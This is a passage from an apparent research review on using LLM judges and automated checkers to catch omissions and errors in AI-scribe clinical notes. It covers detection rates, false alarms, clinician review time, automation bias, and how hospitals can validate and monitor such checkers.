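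3. The judge looks for the fact in the note and answers that it is absent.
4. Another call searches the note again for a passage that records the allergy.
5. If the search finds nothing, a critical fact is absent, so the pipeline flags the note and names the allergy.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean notes. For critical omissions, it flagged 39.7%.

The last step, turning verdicts on individual facts into a decision about the whole note, affects how many omissions the checker catches. With about 38 facts to check, one missing fact lowers the share present by less than three percentage points, a change easily lost among small differences between notes. On a subset of the notes, the team compared two ways of using the same verdicts, with false alarms held at 2.1%. Averaging the verdicts into a score caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging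 any absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

The closed questions also matter more than the list. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which checks every fact separately, reached 0.79.

The second form does everything in one model call. It uses a prompt that GEPA wrote during an early search, which tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge ran without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the judge gave nearly every clean note a perfect 10, so the team flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 58.9% of those with critical omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

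| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but a clinician who sees a score of 9 has to reread the whole note, whereas the pipeline shows them what to look for. The pipeline is poor at spotting fabrications, because adding an invented statement to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it needs a second checker to catch them.

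The pipeline and the single prompt both fail when a fact is missing from one part of the note but restated in another. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about as often as it flagged clean notes.

The pipeline may also have had an advantage because it works much like the process that built the test. A different fact-listing method with its own prompts did about as well on paired discrimination, which makes this less of a concern. A physician who co-wrote the study also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which system, the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. But no outside clinician has judged whether the benchmark's omissions are failures of documentation.

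### The thresholds fail on real scribe notes

In the benchmark, a flawed note lacks one fact and a clean note has all the listed facts. Notes from real scribes are less uniform. The team ran three of its judges on 261 census notes, using the benchmark's flagging rules. The census panel had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no error of any kind in the other 174.

| Checker | Benchmark: caught | Benchmark: false alarms | Scribe notes: caught | Scribe notes: false alarms |
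|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose, but false alarms rose so much that neither fact-listing method stayed within the 10% limit. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts missing from each scribe note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the alarms counted as false are probably correct, because the census panel was strict about what it called an error and the earlier searches may have missed omissions. The single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital that changes its scribe would need to set the threshold again.

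Lowering the single prompt's threshold to 8 reduced its false alarms to nine of the 174 notes without omissions (5.2%), and it caught 28 of the 87 notes with omissions (32.2%). The best ordinary judge flagged 26 of the notes with omissions and 17 of the others, so the single prompt's advantage was much smaller than in the benchmark. The new threshold was also chosen using the same notes it was tested on, so it might do worse on others.

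The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its threshold. It flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them its explanation appeared to match the omission the panel had found. A word-matching program made that comparison, so the count is approximate.

### When there is no transcript to list from

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether LLM judges could recognise incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. They used three models, including GPT-5 Mini, with prompts ranging from a three-point scale to a detailed checklist. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. With one exception, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers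 to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

As in the omission benchmark, adding examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers without making them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't advise avoiding weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't warn about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

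On one of the two datasets, judges did no better than chance even with a model-written checklist for each question. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that listing facts helps, because there was no transcript to list facts from. The model had to decide what a good answer would contain from the question and a few similar examples, which is much harder than listing what two people said.

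AUC was higher on the other dataset, at 0.85 to 0.93, where clinicians had written the checklists. DeLucia and colleagues set this result aside because another model, GPT-4.1, had used the same checklists to decide which answers were complete. The result shows that different models' judgments about whether a listed item is present can match, but not that they match clinicians' judgments.

### Flagging the source instead of the note

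A checker can also mark the source sentences that the summary should have covered. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score every source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. CARE shows the clinician any sentence that scores high enough on importance and low enough on coverage, and checks for fabrications separately.

Across five kinds of document, CARE found 89% to 92% of the omissions, but it showed clinicians between 26% and 72% of the source to do so. These detection rates look far better than the results of the omission benchmark. For visit notes, CARE marked about 15 of the 52 sentences in an average conversation, and the published rates imply that only about five of those were omissions. The reference labels also came from GPT-5, a model closely related to the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes.

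CARE's main contribution is a method for setting thresholds. A hospital chooses the share of omissions it is willing to miss on average, say 15%, and the method uses labelled local documents to find thresholds that meet this target with 95% confidence. A 15% target requires at least 19 documents, because the p-value must be below 0.05. If the checker misses nothing, n documents give the lowest possible p-value, 0.85ⁿ. This is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19.

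Replacing a borrowed threshold with a local one is a sensible response to the problem with the scribe notes. The guarantee applies only on average, and only to documents like those in the calibration set. Bedi and colleagues found that at least one omission went unmarked in 56% to 94% of long documents.

OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to show clinicians fewer sentences. It learned from 5,000 hospital admissions which sentences in a patient's record tend to be reflected in the summaries clinicians write. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks which of them are missing from it.

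Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them accepted 56.4% of the suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both accepted 28.4%. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, those figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. Learning from past summaries therefore seems to give better suggestions than asking a model what matters. The study didn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed. It also didn't mix in any suggestions known to be wrong, so the clinicians may have accepted suggestions too readily.

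### When a shorter note is better

All of these tests assume that a fact missing from the note should have been there. But good clinicians leave out a great deal, and a checker that required every fact would make notes worse, because they would be slower to read and important details, such as an allergy, could be harder to find.

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests whether a note includes the facts from the transcript, which is a stricter standard than good documentation. Their model listed 42 required facts per consultation, while human authors had listed 24, so they chose the omissions from a shorter list of core facts. When the pipeline flagged missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

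The objection is even stronger for CARE's labels. In one set of hospital discharge records, GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences as important omissions, or about 219 sentences per patient, for summaries that average about 36. Many of the 219 repeat one another, but even without the repeats, there are too many to include in a usable summary.

It is weaker for critical facts, since hardly anyone would defend leaving out a drug allergy to save space. But people disagree about what is critical. The physician on Fox's team regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags and at first called only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician called six critical and all ten clinically important. Two clinicians labelled visit notes for the CARE study. CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so it met the 15% target for only one of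 them.

OmitEHR learns what belongs in a summary from what clinicians have written, rather than setting a rule. This rewards brevity, but it also copies clinicians' habits. If doctors at a hospital routinely forget to record why they stopped a medicine, the model will learn that the reason doesn't belong in a summary.

A hospital testing a checker could instead have clinicians list beforehand the facts that each type of document must contain. For a visit note that ends in a prescription, these might be the drug, the dose, any allergies and the warning signs that should bring the patient back. The test set should also include short notes that the clinicians consider complete, so that a checker scores worse if it flags trivial details as missing.

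## Does automated checking save clinicians work?

The usual case for automatic checkers is an argument about workload:

1. AI drafts contain errors, so someone must check them.
2. Careful checking is slow.
3. Clinicians are short of time.
4. Therefore a machine should do the checking.

Drafts need checking. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it (Taylor 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Clinicians are also short of time. Before they adopted scribes, primary care clinicians in a large US study spent about an hour in the electronic record for every hour of patient care, according to NEJM Clinician.

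The conclusion that automated checking saves work is less secure, because a check saves time only if the clinician then reads less. A clinician who still reads every note in full has the warnings to deal with as well.

### How long careful checking takes

A thorough check can be slow. In the VeriFact study, Chung and colleagues report 1,618 hours for 39,870 judgements (three for each statement), or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need about 73 minutes to check a summary with 30 statements, such as the one about the man with the infected bile duct.

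This overstates the time needed by a clinician who knows the patient. The clinicians in the study had to search an unfamiliar record, whereas a treating doctor already knows why the patient needed a breathing tube. A treating doctor can also check several statements with one look at the medication list, and doesn't have to choose between the labels Not Supported and Not Addressed. But part of that speed comes from relying on memory, which can be wrong. The estimate also depends on whether the clinician checks individual claims or whole sentences. The same summary has only six sentences, which would take 15 minutes at the same rate, though a sentence probably takes longer to check than a single claim.

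An LLM judge can score a whole document faster than a physician can. Genovese and colleagues report that physicians took about ten minutes to score a summary with the PDSQI-9, while the LLM judge took 22 seconds. They also describe a study of medical question-answering in which an LLM judge cut evaluation time from about six hours to 35 minutes. This saves time for people who test AI systems. Doctors don't fill in a nine-item rubric when they sign a discharge summary, so the judge can't save them those ten minutes in a clinic.

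In live use, clinicians spend only a few minutes on each note. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital. With the AI scribe, the clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes per consultation on documentation, including editing, so reading the draft took less time than that. For shorter texts, *Editing with AI* (2025) found that doctors took an average of 27.9 seconds to edit an AI-drafted answer to a patient's question.

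Clinicians therefore can't be checking every statement as thoroughly as the VeriFact clinicians did. They may not need to, since they remember the visit, but they may also be missing errors.

### How carefully clinicians read drafts

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in drafts. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

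The result may not carry over directly to visit notes, because the physicians were answering simulated messages. It also depends heavily on which errors the team chose, because only four drafts were faulty. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. LLM judges are much worse at omissions, so a human reader may help most with those, even if that reader misses a lot.

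Records of edits in live use are harder to interpret. In Taylor's pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI notes and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. They may have read those 143 notes and found nothing to fix, since physicians who assessed drafts reported no problems in 68% of them. Editing also varied widely between physicians, whose individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

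Larger datasets confirm that most clinicians edit their drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the vocabulary: 175 were moderate editors, 28 made much larger changes, and only four left the drafts almost untouched. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that, across 62,811 note sections, clinicians deleted an average of 3.4 sentences and added 2.6 per section. But an edit shows only that the clinician read that passage, and a doctor who tidies the history can still overlook a wrong dose in the plan.

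Editing doesn't always improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes from simulated consultations, some by an AI system called g-AMIE and some by human clinicians. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including diagnoses and treatment plans.

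Clinicians also report that they don't check everything. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. The 56 who regularly used AI for documentation, mostly ChatGPT, said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). The real share checked may be lower, because people often overstate their good habits. However, clinicians may still read the outputs they don't check line by line.

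Clinicians may also check less as a product proves reliable. Delegates described this at a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator, according to Fox and colleagues. A scribe that makes fewer errors could therefore leave clinicians less likely to notice the remaining errors.

### Relying on the checker's verdict

If an automatic checker reports that a note has no errors, a busy doctor may only skim the note. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it, suggests that this risk is serious.

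*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

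Reading a mammogram differs from checking a note, so these percentages can't predict what would happen with a text checker. But over-reliance could be worse with a text checker, for two reasons. First, the radiologists had the image in front of them, while a doctor has to open a transcript or search a record to verify a note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Second, when a good checker passes a note, it would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so doctors would have few chances to learn that it makes mistakes.

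Having the checker explain its verdict may not solve this, because the same review found that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Bedi and colleagues directly tested how flags affect clinicians' review of clinical text in a preliminary study of CARE, the system that marks source sentences a summary may have left out. Across 75 clinician reviews, coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% without CARE to 79.0% with it, and review time did not increase. The 79.0% apparently includes omissions that CARE marked but the clinician didn't identify. The share that clinicians found themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%.

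The flags therefore seem to have helped clinicians find more omissions in about the same time. That makes the summaries safer but doesn't reduce the workload. The gap between the two figures suggests that clinicians overlooked or dismissed many correct flags.

### How much time AI drafts save

If checking takes longer than drafting saves, a scribe adds to the clinician's work. The best evidence on the savings comes from randomised trials.

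In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or write notes as usual. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Nabla reduced time spent in the note by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

The AI scribe Nabla had a small effect on documentation time. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for Nabla users and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds for the control group, a difference of 23 seconds between the two reductions. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it had no effect on their other notes, it saved nearly 80 seconds on each note where they used it.

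Another trial randomly divided 66 practitioners into three waves of 22 and gave each wave an AI scribe at a different time, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day without a loss of note quality.

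Non-randomised studies have found savings of a similar size. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US centres, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft advertised a saving of five minutes per encounter, while two studies measured less than one minute.

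| Study | Clinicians | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 238 in three groups, randomised | −9.5% (95% interval −17.2% to −1.8%) |
| The same trial, DAX | As above | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| UW Health trial | 66, randomised | −22 minutes a day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581, not randomised | −16.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours (−18.3 to −13.7) |
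| Tan and Heng | 9, observed with and without a scribe | 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation |
| DAX cohort | 99, matched with peers | 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient |
| Abridge, before and after | 332, no control group | 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note |

These savings already account for whatever reviewing the clinicians did. In most of the studies that timed individual notes or visits, the scribe saved less than a minute, so a more thorough human review that added a minute per note would cancel the saving. This is the best argument for automating the check.

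Even the measured savings don't necessarily give clinicians free time. Tan and Heng found no significant change in total time per patient. In Rotenstein's study, total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than documentation time did. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that work outside normal hours didn't change significantly. The investigators suggest that clinicians may spend some of the saved time on other tasks, including reviewing documentation for accuracy.

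Scribes may be worth having for reasons other than saving time. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported less burnout and a lower mental workload. One of Rotenstein's co-investigators, quoted in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, said the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. A checker that produces many false alarms could reduce the benefit to physicians' well-being even if it adds little time.

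Scribes can also create work for later readers. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time documenting but their notes grew longer. Studies of documentation time don't measure the extra reading for the next doctor who opens the record.

Results for other kinds of text are mixed. In *Editing with AI*, doctors took 52.0 seconds to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to edit a draft, a saving of 46%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved only about 20 seconds per reply in a New York University study, and that reviewing and editing could offset this. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found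 that drafts could add editing work in some cases.

A more accurate AI draft may not be quicker to sign. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI reports on 24 cases as about equal to their own writing, but review took as long as before because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. The study was very small.

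### Answers that link to their sources

Software can also make checking faster by showing the clinician where each statement comes from. Gao, Balu and colleagues tested this approach at Duke University in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Scout searches a patient's record, answers questions about it, and links each claim to the passage that supports it.

Twenty physicians, nurses and other staff each worked on ten cases in their own specialty, such as preparing a patient's information for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five cases and only the patient's record for the other five, in random order. The team told them to verify their work when they used Scout, and the recorded times include waiting for Scout's answers.

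With Scout, the average time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6% (95% interval 31.1% to 43.5%). Senior physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Scores with Scout were non-inferior for accuracy, completeness and relevance, using a margin of half a point, and the completeness score was 0.84 points higher.

This is a much bigger saving than in the scribe trials, and the quality check makes it more convincing. But the trial compared Scout with searching by hand, so it can't show how much of the saving came from the links. The participants also knew nothing about the patients beforehand. A treating doctor, who would have less to look up, might save less.

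Gao and colleagues also tested an automatic checker based on VeriFact's method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They manually reviewed all 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs. The checker had passed 170 claims, all correctly, and flagged 17. Eleven of the flags were wrong because the record did support the claim, two were for true claims that lacked a proper citation, and the other four were for factual problems.

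A clinician who spent 2.4 minutes on each of the 11 wrong flags would lose about 26 minutes over the five outputs. These five were unusual because they contained a third of all the flags from the 70 outputs the checker examined. Scout's links would probably also make each flag quicker to resolve.

### The time needed for 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, 50 of which are unsafe, and each note takes three minutes to read. Based on the paper's labels, GPT-4o after MedVAL training would flag 129 notes and miss about ten unsafe ones. Based on the corrected labels, it would flag 243 and miss about five.

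| What clinicians read | Reading time | Unsafe notes that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 notes, without a checker | 3,000 minutes | 0 |
| Only the 129 flagged notes | 387 minutes | About 10 |
| Only the 243 flagged notes (labels corrected) | 729 minutes | About 5 |
| All 1,000 notes, with flags | 3,000 minutes, plus time for false alarms | 0 |

Reading only the flagged notes cuts checking time by 76% to 87%, entirely because nobody reads the rest. Doing so would also break NHS England's rule on checking notes.

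Clinicians who read everything and also see the flags save time only if the flags make them read faster. If each false alarm takes an extra minute, they would have to read each note about 5 seconds faster to make up for the checker's 89 false alarms, or about 12 seconds faster for the 198 counted with the corrected labels. The CARE study found no increase in review time, but no clear saving either.

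A clinic could compromise by having clinicians skim each unflagged note for one minute. With 129 flags, the total would be 1,258 minutes. The time saved still comes from reading less carefully, and a quick skim is unlikely to catch a plausible but wrong dose.

However, clinicians who read every note still miss some unsafe ones. If they catch only a third, as the physicians did with faulty drafts in Biro's simulation, reading all 1,000 notes leaves about 33 of the 50 unsafe notes uncorrected. Suppose flagging an unsafe note raises the chance that they catch it to two-thirds. Reading only the 129 flagged notes would then leave about 23 uncorrected, so it would be faster and safer than reading all 1,000 without flags. Reading all 1,000 with flags would leave about 20.

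The result reverses if clinicians read carefully. If they catch 90% of unsafe notes with or without a flag, reading every note leaves five unsafe notes uncorrected, while reading only the flagged notes leaves 14. A hospital therefore needs to measure how many errors its own clinicians catch before it decides which notes they can skip.

The calculation also changes if clinicians already sign some notes unread. If they skip 300 of the 1,000, and these are as likely to be unsafe as the rest, about 15 unsafe notes go into the record unread. The checker would flag about 39 of the 300, including 12 of the unsafe ones. Reading those 39 adds 117 minutes of work and reduces the number of unread unsafe notes from 15 to three.

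A checker saves substantial time only when it lets clinicians skip notes they would otherwise read. Where clinicians already sign notes unread, it can make the record safer but will probably add a little work. A hospital that buys a checker should decide whether it wants to save time or make records safer, because it can't count the same unread notes toward both.

### The cost of building and renewing the reference standard

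Testing a checker also takes clinicians' time. Suppose three clinicians label each note and each spends ten minutes on it, about as long as physicians took with the PDSQI-9. Labelling 200 notes would then take 100 hours. If 5% of notes are unsafe, only about ten of the 200 would be unsafe, too few to estimate sensitivity well. To include about 100 unsafe notes, a random sample would have to contain 2,000 notes, which would take 1,000 hours to label.

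Reading only the 129 flagged notes in every 1,000 saves 2,613 minutes, so the clinic would have to process about 23,000 notes to recover the 1,000 hours spent on labelling. The 31 physicians in Taylor's pilot produced 7,545 AI notes in two months. At that rate, a group of the same size would recover the hours in about six months, and a large hospital could recover them much sooner. If clinicians continue to read every note, the hospital never recovers the time and has to justify the labelling on safety grounds.

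Finding people to do the work can also be difficult. Taylor's team asked each physician to assess 20 notes, for a total of 620 assessments, but received 356 despite repeated reminders. The form took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in. A test that takes ten minutes per note would probably need paid or protected time.

The hospital has to repeat some of this work when its software changes. It can test a new version of the checker on the old notes and labels, which takes little clinician time. A new scribe may make different errors, so clinicians need to label a sample of its notes. Gao and colleagues plan to have clinicians review outputs for each new use of Scout and add them to a reference set, which spreads the work over time.

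Another way to reduce clinicians' labelling work is to have a stronger model do most of it. Bedi and colleagues compared GPT-5's omission labels with those of two clinicians. On hospital summaries, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians at an F1 of 0.80, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.85. On visit notes, the figures were 0.66 and 0.72. These results are close enough to make model labels useful for setting thresholds, but the thresholds control only the errors that GPT-5 recognises. Clinicians still need to label a smaller sample to find out which errors it misses.

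## Putting a checker into use and monitoring it

A checker's effect on workload and safety depends on where a hospital puts it. A checker that is good enough for one use may be unsafe in another, because its mistakes reach different people.

### Four uses and the evidence each one needs

| Use | Main danger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting or rewriting drafts before a clinician sees them | The checker deletes something true, and the signer never knows it was there | Clinicians compare drafts from before and after filtering with the source, and label the deleted text too |
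| Marking doubtful passages for the signer | The signer reads the unmarked passages less carefully | The share of marks that point to a real error, and the errors left in signed notes with and without marks |
| Deciding which notes get human review | A faulty note enters the record unread | Sensitivity for serious errors on the hospital's own notes, including notes that the checker passed |
| Auditing samples afterwards | A wrong error rate leads to a wrong decision about the product | Recent sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of notes |

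TORTUS, a scribe used in the UK, already filters its drafts with a tool called the Shell. Its maker says the Shell compares each draft with the transcript and anything the clinician typed in, then removes or rewrites unsupported text before the clinician sees the note. This description appears in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing regulatory questions on real products.

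In real consultations, the source supported an average of 97.0% of each note without the company's safeguards and 98.9% with them. Both figures come from an automated measure that checks only the text left in the note, so the score would barely change if the safeguards deleted a correctly recorded allergy.

NHS England is developing a hospital summariser that uses a final model call to list doubtful points for the clinician to check. The clinician sees the list beside the summary and the original notes, and can then accept each section, send it for editing or have someone rewrite it.

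Stanford audits 10% of sessions in ChatEHR, a system that lets clinicians question a patient's record and is most often used to write summaries. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the check, which is adapted from VeriFact, and reports an estimated 0.73 hallucinations (statements that the record doesn't support) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that it contradicts) per summary. The true numbers could be higher, because a checker misses errors, or lower, because it also raises false alarms, as a similar one often did in the Scout study.

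### Validating a checker on local notes

Thresholds from a benchmark can fail on real notes, so a hospital needs to test the checker on its own.

1. Sample real notes from every clinic, template and language that the checker will cover, before anyone deletes the transcripts.
2. Run the checker on all of them and hide its verdicts. Draw random samples from the flagged notes and the passed notes, taking a larger share of the flagged ones.
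3. Mix the two samples and have clinicians label them against the review standard, with the source beside them, without knowing which notes the checker flagged.
4. Weight the results back to the true mix of flagged and passed notes.
5. Set the threshold by comparing the cost of a miss with the cost of a false alarm.
6. Run the checker silently on new notes, recording its verdicts without showing them to anyone.
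7. Go live in one clinic, then extend to others while clinicians keep labelling random samples.

Hiding the verdicts matters because people tend to agree with a flag, as the clinicians in the scribe census may have done.

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes in a month and the checker flags 1,000. Clinicians label 200 of the flagged notes and 300 of the unflagged ones.

| | Notes in the month | Labelled | Faulty | Each labelled note represents | Estimated faulty notes |
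|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 notes | 400 |
| Passed | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 30 notes | 180 |

An estimated 580 notes (5.8%) are faulty. The checker catches 400 of them, a sensitivity of 69%, and passes 8,820 of the 9,420 sound notes, a specificity of 94%. Without the weights, it would seem to catch 80 of 86 faulty notes (93%) and pass only 294 of 414 sound ones (71%). The unweighted figures greatly overstate the checker's ability to catch errors because the sample underrepresents the notes it passed.

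The checker's sensitivity is also very uncertain because only six faulty notes were found among those it passed. The 95% interval for the share of passed notes that are faulty runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 86%. To narrow that range, clinicians need to label more of the passed notes, which is tedious because nearly all of them are sound.

The hospital can also use these labels to set the threshold. Suppose a more sensitive setting would also have flagged 50 of the 300 labelled notes that the checker passed, including four of the six faulty ones. Over the month, the checker would catch 120 more faulty notes and raise 1,380 more false alarms, or 11.5 for each extra catch. If each false alarm takes a minute to review, clinicians would spend 11.5 minutes on false alarms for each additional faulty note caught. That is a small amount of time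 for catching a missing drug allergy, but a lot for catching text under the wrong heading. The hospital should confirm the new setting during the silent run, because four notes are little evidence on which to base a decision.

A silent run can also show that a safeguard targets a rare problem. TORTUS has a second safeguard that blocks improper instructions typed by the user. It reduced unsupported text in simulated consultations, where testers had planted such instructions. When the company ran it in the background on real consultations, it had no significant effect because clinicians rarely typed such instructions.

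But silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the checker, including whether they read less carefully as they come to trust it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) suggests tracking how long users spend on review and how much they edit. These are indirect signs of how carefully they read, since a careful review of a good note may also be quick.

Voluntary error reports are an even weaker guide. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) found that users of a hospital-wide assistant sent less feedback after its pilot ended. A fall in complaints may therefore mean only that people have stopped reporting problems.

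### When the writer and the checker share a model

A model that misreads a phrase while writing a note may misread it again while checking the note. Fox and colleagues found a consultation in which the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, yet two of the AI scribes recorded it as given. If the model that wrote either note also checked it, it could miss the retraction again.

Tests with planted errors can hide this problem, because the planted errors may not be ones the writing model tends to make. Suppose a checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors but only 50 of 100 errors the model made. A developer who tested only planted errors would report a sensitivity of 80%.

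The hospital can measure the lower figure by having clinicians label a random sample of real drafts without seeing the checker's verdicts. The clinicians can find errors that the checker passed, so the hospital can count how many of the writer's own errors it misses. To test whether the shared model is the cause, the hospital can run a checker from a different model family on the same labelled notes. If the second checker catches 75 of the 100 natural errors but does no better than the first on the planted ones, the shared model is the likely cause.

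Using several different models may help. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did (a kappa of 0.906 against 0.841 on one set of questions). The models are old and the questions weren't clinical. A panel also can't correct a misheard drug name if all its models use the same transcript.

### Errors that remain after filtering

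If a hospital uses the same checker to filter drafts and to audit the finished notes, the audit will undercount the remaining errors, even when the writer and the checker have nothing in common. For example, if a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and the checker catches 80, staff can correct those 80. The audit will then find almost none of the other 20, because the checker has already missed them once. The notes will appear nearly perfect even though a fifth of the original errors remain.

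If those 100 errors were spread across 1,000 notes, with no more than one per note, then 2% of the finished notes are faulty. A random sample of 300 finished notes would contain about six faulty ones, and the chance that it contains none is well under 1%. Clinicians who carefully compare those 300 notes with their sources should therefore find some of the errors that the audit missed.

The people monitoring a checker have to choose the notes they review at random. TORTUS can send notes that score badly on its automated measure to a clinical administrator, who has up to 14 days to review them before the system deletes the data. This is useful for investigating known failures, but the administrator won't see a faulty note that scored well. Adding a few random notes to the same queue would fix this.

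The rise from 97.0% to 98.9% may have the same weakness. The Shell and the automated measure both look for text that the source doesn't support, so a statement that gets past one may get past the other. By the company's figures, unsupported text fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, a reduction of 63%. If another 1% of the text was unsupported but neither system could detect it, the true fall was from 4.0% to 2.1%, or 48%. The company had hoped that clinicians would label notes using a rubric agreed at a workshop, but the workshop didn't produce one. The company used GPT-5.2 to measure unsupported text that could affect clinical decisions, partly because time was short.

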